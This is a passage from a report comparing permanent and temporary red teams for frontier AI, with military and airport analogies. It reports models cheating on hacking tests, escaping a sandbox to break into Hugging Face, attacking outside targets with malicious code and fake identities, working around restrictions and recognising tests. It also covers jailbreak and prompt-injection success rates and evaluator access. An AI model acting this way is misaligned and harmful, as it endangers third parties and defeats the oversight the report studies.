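| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures because the AI model AISI used to review every run may have missed some cheating, even though AISI checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. If AISI ran each model about 475 times and the runs were independent, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably could not.

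In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have worked against less secure systems.

When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable check. AISI therefore has staff read the records of its published tests by hand, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. An outside team with a few days before a launch may not have time to do this.

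The cheating study also shows an advantage of having a permanent team. AISI could compare three successive OpenAI models on its hacking tests and see that cheating had not clearly increased as the models became more capable. A team hired to test only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a single figure and no way to tell whether it was unusual.

### An attack on real people, then a simulated one

A week after publishing the cheating study, AISI discovered that models in its tests had targeted real people and organisations. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the models had access to the open internet during the tests, with some safety filters switched off, to show what the models could do.

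AISI's technical report, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, records 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Dunton reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a piece of open-source software and created false online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

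AISI had already strengthened its security after the incident with the impossible task, which threatened its own systems, but this later incident threatened outsiders. Military red teams work under rules of engagement because an attack that strays outside its target can hurt people who never agreed to take part. AISI has since added network controls and monitoring. In October it published an update on these changes and the remaining work.

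The Red Team then built a test in which a model could attempt the same kind of attack without reaching any real target. The team gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the responses of every website and tool. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra made out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). In some runs, it made useful contributions to a simulated software project to win the developers' trust, then submitted malicious code.

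When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on ambiguous instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because real users often give ambiguous instructions. In runs that AISI picked as especially likely to go out of scope, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning. It tried to ask the user for permission 81 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In a separate test, Astra helped with AI safety research at a simulated company, and AISI found no sabotage.

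OpenAI published these results on 3 September, the day it released Astra. In the same document, it wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI published its own account on 28 September. It reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models had.

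Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's comparison drew partly on simulations of about 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, while AISI had chosen situations that tempt a model to attack. But OpenAI's summary of the AISI test gave figures only for Astra. Unlike the FAA's red team, AISI could publish its own findings, so readers learned that Astra had done worse than its predecessors on this test.

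### When a model recognises the test

Airport screeners sometimes knew about covert tests because of a leak or because the testers always used the same bag. An AI model can detect a test from its contents, such as a simulated website that behaves oddly. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

AISI's own systems have revealed information about the institute to an AI agent. In April 2026 it reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

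Newer models show more signs of evaluation awareness. When OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning suggested awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI compared only cases where neither model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that evaluation awareness explains Astra's better score, but the check can't detect awareness that the model doesn't write down.

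Apollo Research, a private evaluator, found higher rates in tests designed to reveal deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of runs, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The rate was 50.6 per cent at Astra's highest setting. Given these rates and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

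Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much this affected Astra.

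The July incident and the September test leave AISI to choose between realistic tests on the live internet, which can endanger outsiders, and safe simulations, which models can recognise more easily. Because a permanent team publishes its methods and reuses its tools, and companies train models on large amounts of public text, later models may also learn what an AISI test looks like. TSA dealt with a similar risk by making testers wait before they returned to an airport, but AISI would have to vary its simulations.

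### What the companies still control

AISI cannot compel a company to provide a model, and its access varies. It could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. For Astra, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations", which left the choice of testers partly to OpenAI. It also planned to recommend security controls to the testers, which was sensible after the summer's incidents but gave it some influence over how they ran their tests.

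Companies also influence what counts as a failure. AISI's safeguard tests look for answers that break the company's own policy, and in the GPT-5.5 test OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. A dangerous request that the policy allowed, or that OpenAI left off its list, would not have counted as a failure. The NRC's limits on mock attackers have a similar effect, although there a regulator sets them. AISI could reduce the problem by adding its own requests and reporting the results separately.

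Even when AISI finds a serious weakness, the public may not learn which model has it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the model that an expert broke in ten minutes, and AISI says it did not intend the report to compare models or developers. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and withholding technical details avoids helping attackers. But a hospital choosing between two AI systems can't use a warning about an unnamed one, and the developer is under less pressure to improve. AISI has since named models in its posts on cheating and on Astra, so cooperation doesn't always require anonymity.

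The situation is different for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone, including AISI, can download and test such a model without the developer's consent, but AISI has little chance of getting a flaw fixed. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and users can cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse.

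### The American centre

AISI's nearest American counterpart is CAISI, a part of NIST previously called the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. Later that year they worked together to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

The partnership continued after the change of name, and in July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading American models. CAISI has also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them easier to hijack through prompt injection than leading American ones.

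CAISI describes its mission as measuring and improving the security of AI systems. In the competition it wrote about, more than 400 members of the public made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. CAISI helped design the analysis and arranged to receive data on the attacks. This work will improve its later tests, but it differs from attacking one company's safeguards in repeated rounds, as AISI did with GPT-5.6.

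The American government may have more influence over when a model comes out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch in June. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This shows that a government can delay a general release without a formal power to do so, at least when the company cooperates. OpenAI doesn't say which part of the government made the request, so this is not evidence of CAISI's own authority.

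## Company red teams, short outside contracts and public competitions

Most red teaming of frontier AI happens inside the companies that build it, under agreements with outside testers, or in public competitions. Company teams can last for years, but their employer decides what to do with their findings. Outside testers are more independent, but the company under review can often cut material from what they publish, and one tester had access to a new OpenAI model for only three days. Competitions attract hundreds of attackers, who disperse afterward, and their attacks are kept as data.

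### Company teams

Anthropic has a standing team, the Frontier Red Team, which it says tests the full extent of what AI systems can do and tries to anticipate what comes next. Much of the team's recent published work has little to do with breaking Anthropic's own safeguards. In one post, the team warns that GLM-5.3, another developer's model, can build complete cyber exploits and has no meaningful safeguards. In another, it introduces a service that looks for flaws in open-source software.

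A permanent team can run the same test on successive models. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the team had models write flight software for a simulated attack drone. Each model got 12 launches per trial and could improve its code after each one. Claude Opus 5's software hit a brightly coloured parked vehicle on 80 per cent of launches, while software from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, hit it on 15 per cent. No model's software could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or took evasive action. All the models' software flew the same randomised scenarios, so the team can reuse them on later models to see how quickly the danger is growing.

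These results show what models can do for someone who has access to them, but not how hard it would be to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic cites the results as a reason for its new filters against surveillance and weapons work. But the Anthropic team that tracks misuse had already found people using models for these purposes, so it is unclear how much the red team's tests contributed to the filters.

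Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also adopted red teaming. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) criticise such programmes in *Organization Matters* for often treating red teaming as a one-size-fits-all answer to AI safety. OpenAI keeps some of what it learns as a fixed set of old jailbreaks, which it tries on each new model.

Even when testing changes a release, outsiders may not learn who found the problem. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled its latest model after testing revealed safety problems, but does not say whether OpenAI's own red team found them. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes a delay rather than a cancellation.

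The clearest case of a finding that changed a product comes from GPT-4o, a model with a voice feature that OpenAI released in 2024. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tested it alongside OpenAI's staff, and some used the voice feature to impersonate people. OpenAI then restricted the model to preset voices and added a filter that checks its speech as it talks. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught every unauthorised voice, and at least 95 per cent of the speech it flagged was unauthorised. These details come from *OpenAI*, a case study by ControlPlane, a security firm that supplied one of the testers. The firm is advertising its services, but it takes the figures from OpenAI's system card.

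### When the boss wants the defenders to win

Ren and her co-authors interviewed 17 people in China about how their organisations red-team AI. The interviewees included company red teamers, contractors, engineers who red-teamed alongside their main work, and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and nobody had more than four.

Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage requires expensive rework. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

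Another contractor's team, testing weather-prediction software, got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. It also generated fake disaster reports, which managers at first found entertaining enough to use in social media promotion. When the managers understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

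Red teams were also junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Interviewees described distressing work, such as labelling violent or pornographic output, for which most of their companies offered no psychological support. Some people asked to move or left. A company that staffs its red team this way can keep the team for years and still lose what it learns.

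Some teams had little freedom to choose their attacks. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. A test like this can satisfy a regulator without revealing anything the regulator had not already thought of. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would act against the least compliant.

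The study also describes a drawback of familiarity. Red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws suggested by the training, and one researcher said this led them into the developers' "defense trap". The Army's opposing force at Fort Irwin had a similar problem when it kept imitating a Soviet army that no longer existed. But ignoring old methods can be just as harmful. One manager told testers to avoid any attack already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed it, yet AISI was able to break one frontier model with a publicly known flaw.

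The sample is small, and the researchers recruited participants through social networks and referrals, so the study can't show how common these pressures are. It is not evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, which have larger budgets and face different regulators. It does include first-hand descriptions of managers halting attacks and asking for a particular winner, which company insiders seldom give in public.

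### What outside testers see and what they leave behind

OpenAI gave the outside testers in ControlPlane's case study live access to unfinished versions of its models, and they kept testing as OpenAI changed the safeguards. Attacks on Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, worked up to 10 per cent of the time before the fixes and never afterwards in the scenarios OpenAI tried. For Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, OpenAI built a monitor to detect prompt injection. The monitor's detection rate on a set of 77 attacks rose from 79 to 99 per cent.

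These improvements may be smaller against attacks that OpenAI had not seen. Still, the company turned the testers' work into training data and repeatable tests, so OpenAI kept the knowledge after the contracts ended. A new contractor starts without its predecessors' attacks unless the company shares them, whereas a permanent adversary unit would keep its own collection.

Time limits what outside testers can conclude, as Apollo Research found in its three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. METR's pilot, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had a four-week assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally might start operating outside their company's control.

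METR did this work without waiting for a launch. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) described periodic assessments of a whole company as more promising than tests of one model at release. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, so a test just before launch can come too late for some risks. Periodic reviews also give the same evaluators a reason to return.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

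METR has returned to Anthropic several times, and its access has grown. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic showed METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

The next review was less favourable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating AI research. METR later updated its review and published both versions with an explanation of the differences, so outsiders could follow the correction. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match.

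*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If they are correct, this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

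The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions during the publication process. Still, a reviewer who knows a company can block publication may soften criticism without being asked.

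### Employee-like access and its limits

A new arrangement removed the veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot block publication but can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

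The first results of METR's deeper access appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This second finding was adverse, and it concerned the only measure meant to give timely warning.

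METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR writes that Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories.

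METR could at least disclose the cuts and list the kinds of evidence involved. In the airport shoe tests, by contrast, the government's secrecy rules stopped the inspector general from discussing his main finding even with the agency that had to fix the problem. The people at Anthropic who could act on the evidence had it, though everyone else had to trust METR's judgement.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows how much information an edited report can lose without containing anything false. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public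 version didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

| What the outsiders examined | Time or access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Unfinished versions of the model | OpenAI summarised the findings in its system card |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's report | METR published its own review |
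| Agents inside four companies, 2026 | Four-week assessment window | METR noted any cuts that mattered to its conclusions |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Three days for Apollo | OpenAI reported the results in its system card |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could say so |

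A month before the new terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

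METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, which weakens the complaint about independence. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access and METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to the secrecy more than to the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an outside evaluator has no agreed standard to check a company against. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't examine the evaluator's reasoning or develop better standards from it. Anthropic would reply that some of the evidence could help criminals or competitors.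 That is a good reason to withhold a training technique, but a weaker reason to withhold an estimate of how fast research is going.

Deep access also makes the evaluator a target. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credit, according to METR (2026). In May someone probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information leaked, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A company that hands over its secrets can reasonably ask for such precautions, and a small team hired for a week would struggle to take them.

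### The man who wrote OpenAI's launch reports

Many findings by outside testers reach the public only through the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He said that OpenAI's culture was broken and that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

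Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's main argument, that OpenAI looks for problems after it releases a product and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

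Robinson's complaint is about OpenAI's pace and culture, not a hidden test result. Pace and culture affect red teaming because a team that finds a flaw a few days before launch needs somebody willing to postpone the launch. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, where overlapping safeguards stop a single human error from causing a disaster. Those industries have stronger safety systems, but ignored reports, advance warnings and industry pressure have made their mock attacks less useful.

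### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, organised a contest in which members of the public tried to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and participants succeeded at least once against every model. The British and American government institutes and several AI companies helped analyse the results.

"At least once" is a low bar when each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts. CAISI, the American institute, says the models differed sharply in how often they failed, but its summary gives no success rates. ControlPlane gives rates for another Gray Swan contest, in which jailbreaks against chatbots succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 3.7 per cent against o1-mini, 3.6 per cent against o3-mini and 1.9 per cent against o1.

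Rates this low are still a concern, because an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. If each attempt had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of working, about 36 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and some attackers are much better than others, so a skilled one might need far fewer.

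A competition's workforce is temporary, but the attacks it produces can be kept and reused in later tests. In the agent contest, researchers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Some families of attacks worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. CAISI, a permanent institution, arranged to keep data on the competitors' attacks.

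Competitors have wide freedom over their methods, but the organiser chooses the models, the scenarios and what counts as a win. A competitor who suspects that the real weakness is in a company's account checks or a contractor's laptop cannot pursue it. Bug bounties are closer to permanent because they can stay open all year, but the company that pays usually sets the scope and decides which reports deserve money.

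A company would find it harder to suppress results from a public contest than from most private tests, because hundreds of competitors have seen them. A contest also ranks rival models under the same conditions, which a contractor working for one company can't do. But contests are a poor way to follow up on flaws, because no competitor is responsible for checking later whether the developer fixed them.

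### Can software do the remembering?

An automated attacker is a program, often itself an AI model, that generates attacks and tries them on a target. Its owner doesn't lose it to staff turnover and can run it on every new model. It could therefore take over one of a standing unit's jobs, which is to keep a record of all the attacks that have worked and try them again.

Even a fixed collection of old attacks does some of this, but it becomes outdated. CAISI warns that tests need to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each defence, and that models are becoming more robust to known attacks. Also, if a developer trains a model on the collection, a good score may show only that the model has learned the test. AISI's automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks is more useful in this respect because it produces new attacks against the best-defended systems.

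In the Chinese interview study, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One said that people still had to judge much of the harmful content. The study appeared in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so these complaints may be out of date.

One of the contractors worked on a small red team that needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, but good examples were scarce. He picked out the good ones and had ChatGPT rewrite each in many versions. The team had been at a disadvantage against a larger group of defenders, but it then began to lead the exercises.

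This division of labour probably describes what automation can do for a standing unit today. Software can repeat old attacks, vary them and search for new ones at a scale no human team could match. People still have to decide which harms matter, notice when everyone is attacking the wrong part of the system and persuade reluctant managers to fix what they find. A developer that owns an automated attacker can also switch it off, or keep the results to itself as the FAA did with its red team's reports.

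### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, acting on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had reduced their tendency to refuse. They ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment whose only network connection was to an internal server for software packages, and escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that server.

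The attack lasted about four days and left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face detected and contained it before OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face says the attackers took no user data, but it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell stray test code from real malware. This account comes from Rob Lee, writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. He works for neither company but was close to the evidence, having co-written a post-mortem that the Hugging Face team reviewed.

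When the defenders asked leading AI models to help reconstruct the attack, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. OpenAI had relaxed its models' safeguards to make the test realistic, but the people the test harmed were using models with full safeguards. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers.

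The accident had a more visible effect on OpenAI's plans than most deliberate tests have had. On 18 August the company said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Claude had also gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computers during four hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same outside partner had built all four. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

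Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of past tests, found three of the cases, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed some records. Staff found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, including everything from its Frontier Red Team, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious.

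This episode is a good argument for keeping records and for having outsiders ask to see them. Anthropic could look back seven months because it had saved the transcripts, but it found the January break-in only while preparing for an outside review, after its own search had missed it. METR's initial scan of its own tests found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic reported a larger number of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It wrote that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

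In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune and The Business Times reported. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

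## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Six of the eight cases involve a permanent adversary, but none compares a permanent team with an equally skilled temporary one on the same target. The best-measured difference across the cases comes from who runs the test, not from how long the team lasts.

| Case | Permanent? | Who employs the attackers | How free their play is | Who adjudicates | Who receives the report | Evidence of effect |
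|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat | Yes, with closures | Navy, Air Force, contractors | Free to win, using enemy tactics | Instructors, with range instruments | The trainees | Navy kill ratio rose about fivefold, for several reasons |
| National Training Center | Yes | Army | Largely free, with caps on some weapons | Lasers and the centre's trainers | The visiting unit | Most commanders found it very useful, but gains faded |
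| Pentagon networks | Yes | Armed services | Free to enter, seldom to disrupt | Test office and exercise control | Network owners, defence secretary, Congress | Found flaws that short tests missed, according to the test office |
| Millennium Challenge | No | Joint Forces Command | Restricted, then scripted | Exercise control | Joint Forces Command | Two of four main concepts did not go forward |
| Airports | Yes | FAA, then TSA and the inspector general | Free, but the FAA barred some tests | The testers | Agency managers | No lasting gain before 2001, better X-ray screening after 2016 |
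| Nuclear plants | Since 2004 | The industry | Free within a fixed threat limit | NRC inspectors | NRC and the plant, with totals for Congress | Guards lose less often, against limited attackers |
| UK AISI | Yes | British government | Wide, but company policy defines misuse | AISI | The company and partly the public | OpenAI changed safeguards before a release |
| AI companies, contractors and contests | Mixed | Companies, evaluators or nobody | The company or organiser sets the scope | Usually the company or organiser | Mostly the company | OpenAI restricted GPT-4o's voices |

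### Do standing units do better?

A standing unit could outperform temporary teams by finding more flaws, improving the defender or changing a decision. The best evidence on finding flaws comes from the Pentagon, where year-round attacks exposed weaknesses that a decade of short exercises had missed. But standing teams carried out both the year-round attacks and the short exercises, so the additional findings came from longer access or greater realism.

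A useful comparison would have to measure how long each team took to break in, or which flaws only one of them found. Counting successful break-ins would not be enough, because almost every competent attacker gets in. Micah Zenko based his book *Red Team* on 17 case studies and more than 200 interviews, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Think Like the Enemy, Urges Zenko in New Book on Red Teams* (2015). At the book's launch, he said that people who break into buildings and networks for a living "never fail". AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested.

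Topgun is the best evidence that a standing adversary improves the defender, but the comparison is with having almost no adversary. The Army's visiting battalions also learned from a standing adversary, but many lost the benefit within three months. Both cases support regular practice against a convincing enemy. A series of good temporary teams might provide that too, although someone would have to find and train each one.

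Temporary teams have a better record than permanent ones of changing large decisions. Captain Ault's review lasted about four months and led the Navy to create Topgun. The Defense Science Board thought that a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld had perhaps influenced the management of the missile defence programme more than any other outside red team. Its members studied the same data as the intelligence agencies and, in 1998, reached different conclusions about the threat.

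The Board had a reason to be generous, because its recommendations were addressed to Rumsfeld, who was defence secretary by 2003. The commission also had powerful people waiting for its answer, because Congress had created it. The standing teams changed smaller things, such as how passengers pack their laptops for the X-ray machine.

### What else comes with permanence

Standing units tend to have longer access, more practice, better staff and more familiarity with the terrain. Any of these advantages could explain their results, and a temporary team could have some of them too.

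The case of the Pentagon's networks comes closest to isolating the effect of longer access, because similar teams carried out both the short and the long attacks. The evidence is moderately strong, but it is weakened by secrecy and because the later attacks were also more realistic.

The Army's opposing force has far more practice than the visiting units and also fights on home ground, so the effects of the two advantages are hard to separate. It failed five times after poor reconnaissance, which is weak evidence that familiar ground was not enough to win. Topgun is better evidence about practice, because the Air Force reportedly knew similar tactics but seldom rehearsed them against a realistic enemy, and did worse.

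The results from nuclear plants provide almost no evidence about the value of better staff. A trained force replaced borrowed guards and police officers, but the plants' defences and the limits on the attackers also changed, so the effect of the new staff is hard to isolate.

The strongest comparison comes from airports and concerns independence. GAO compared thousands of tests and found that checkpoint screeners caught fewer items when TSA headquarters ran the tests than when local staff did, although both groups of testers worked for the same permanent agency. The likely explanation is that local staff were worse at keeping their tests secret.

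An organization can also keep some of what it has learned without keeping the same people. OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks after the people who wrote them have left, and the Army's regiment keeps its skill through manuals and examinations although two-fifths of its soldiers leave each year. But newcomers can't learn from a stored attack why a similar one failed unless somebody also recorded the reason.

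### How much time a standing team saves

Suppose a team needs six days to learn a target and each test lasts ten days. A fresh team then has four productive days, so twelve fresh teams have 48 in total. One standing team that runs all twelve tests learns the target once, so it has 114 productive days (120 − 6).

The standing team's 66-day advantage assumes that the teams are equally skilled, the target never changes and fresh teams inherit nothing from their predecessors. If the standing team must relearn a share *c* of the target before each of the eleven later tests, it loses 6*c* days each time, and its advantage is 66 × (1 − *c*) days. The advantage falls to 33 days if half the target changes each time, and to zero if all of it does.

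The standing team may also run out of ideas. Suppose each of its productive days is worth 10 per cent less than in the previous test. The table converts its total into days of a fresh team's work.

| Assumption | Twelve fresh teams | One standing team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 48 | 114 |
| Half the target changes between tests | 48 | 81 |
| Ideas lose 10 per cent of their value per test | 48 | 66 |
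| Both | 48 | 47 |
| Nothing changes, but each test lasts 60 days | 648 | 714 |

With both problems, the standing team does slightly worse than the fresh ones. With 60-day tests, its advantage is only about 10 per cent, because six days of learning matter much less. Longer access can therefore replace much of the time that permanence saves. Good notes can too, since the twelve fresh teams would also have 81 productive days if notes halved the learning time for every team after the first.

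These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a standing team can adapt as threats change. The Navy's submarine security programme first looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit. In the mid-1980s it turned to assessing the intelligence agencies' findings, and the Defense Science Board reported that the programme had since taken on terrorism and security in port. By contrast, Fort Irwin's opposing force was still mostly imitating a 1970s Soviet army in 1999.

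### Where findings disappeared

People who run a test can suppress a finding by limiting the permitted moves, or through the adjudication, the script or the report. Limits on moves were the most common and appeared in at least seven of the eight cases. Most had a practical purpose. The Army capped enemy artillery so that visiting units could train the next day, and Pentagon commands protected networks that people were using for real work. The most suspicious limit was at the FAA, where, according to Dzakovic, managers told him to stop testing at an airport that had failed every test.

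Millennium Challenge is the clearest example of altered adjudication. Exercise control set the number of ships lost based on how many were needed for the rest of the game. The NRC is dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which removes the verdict instead of changing it.

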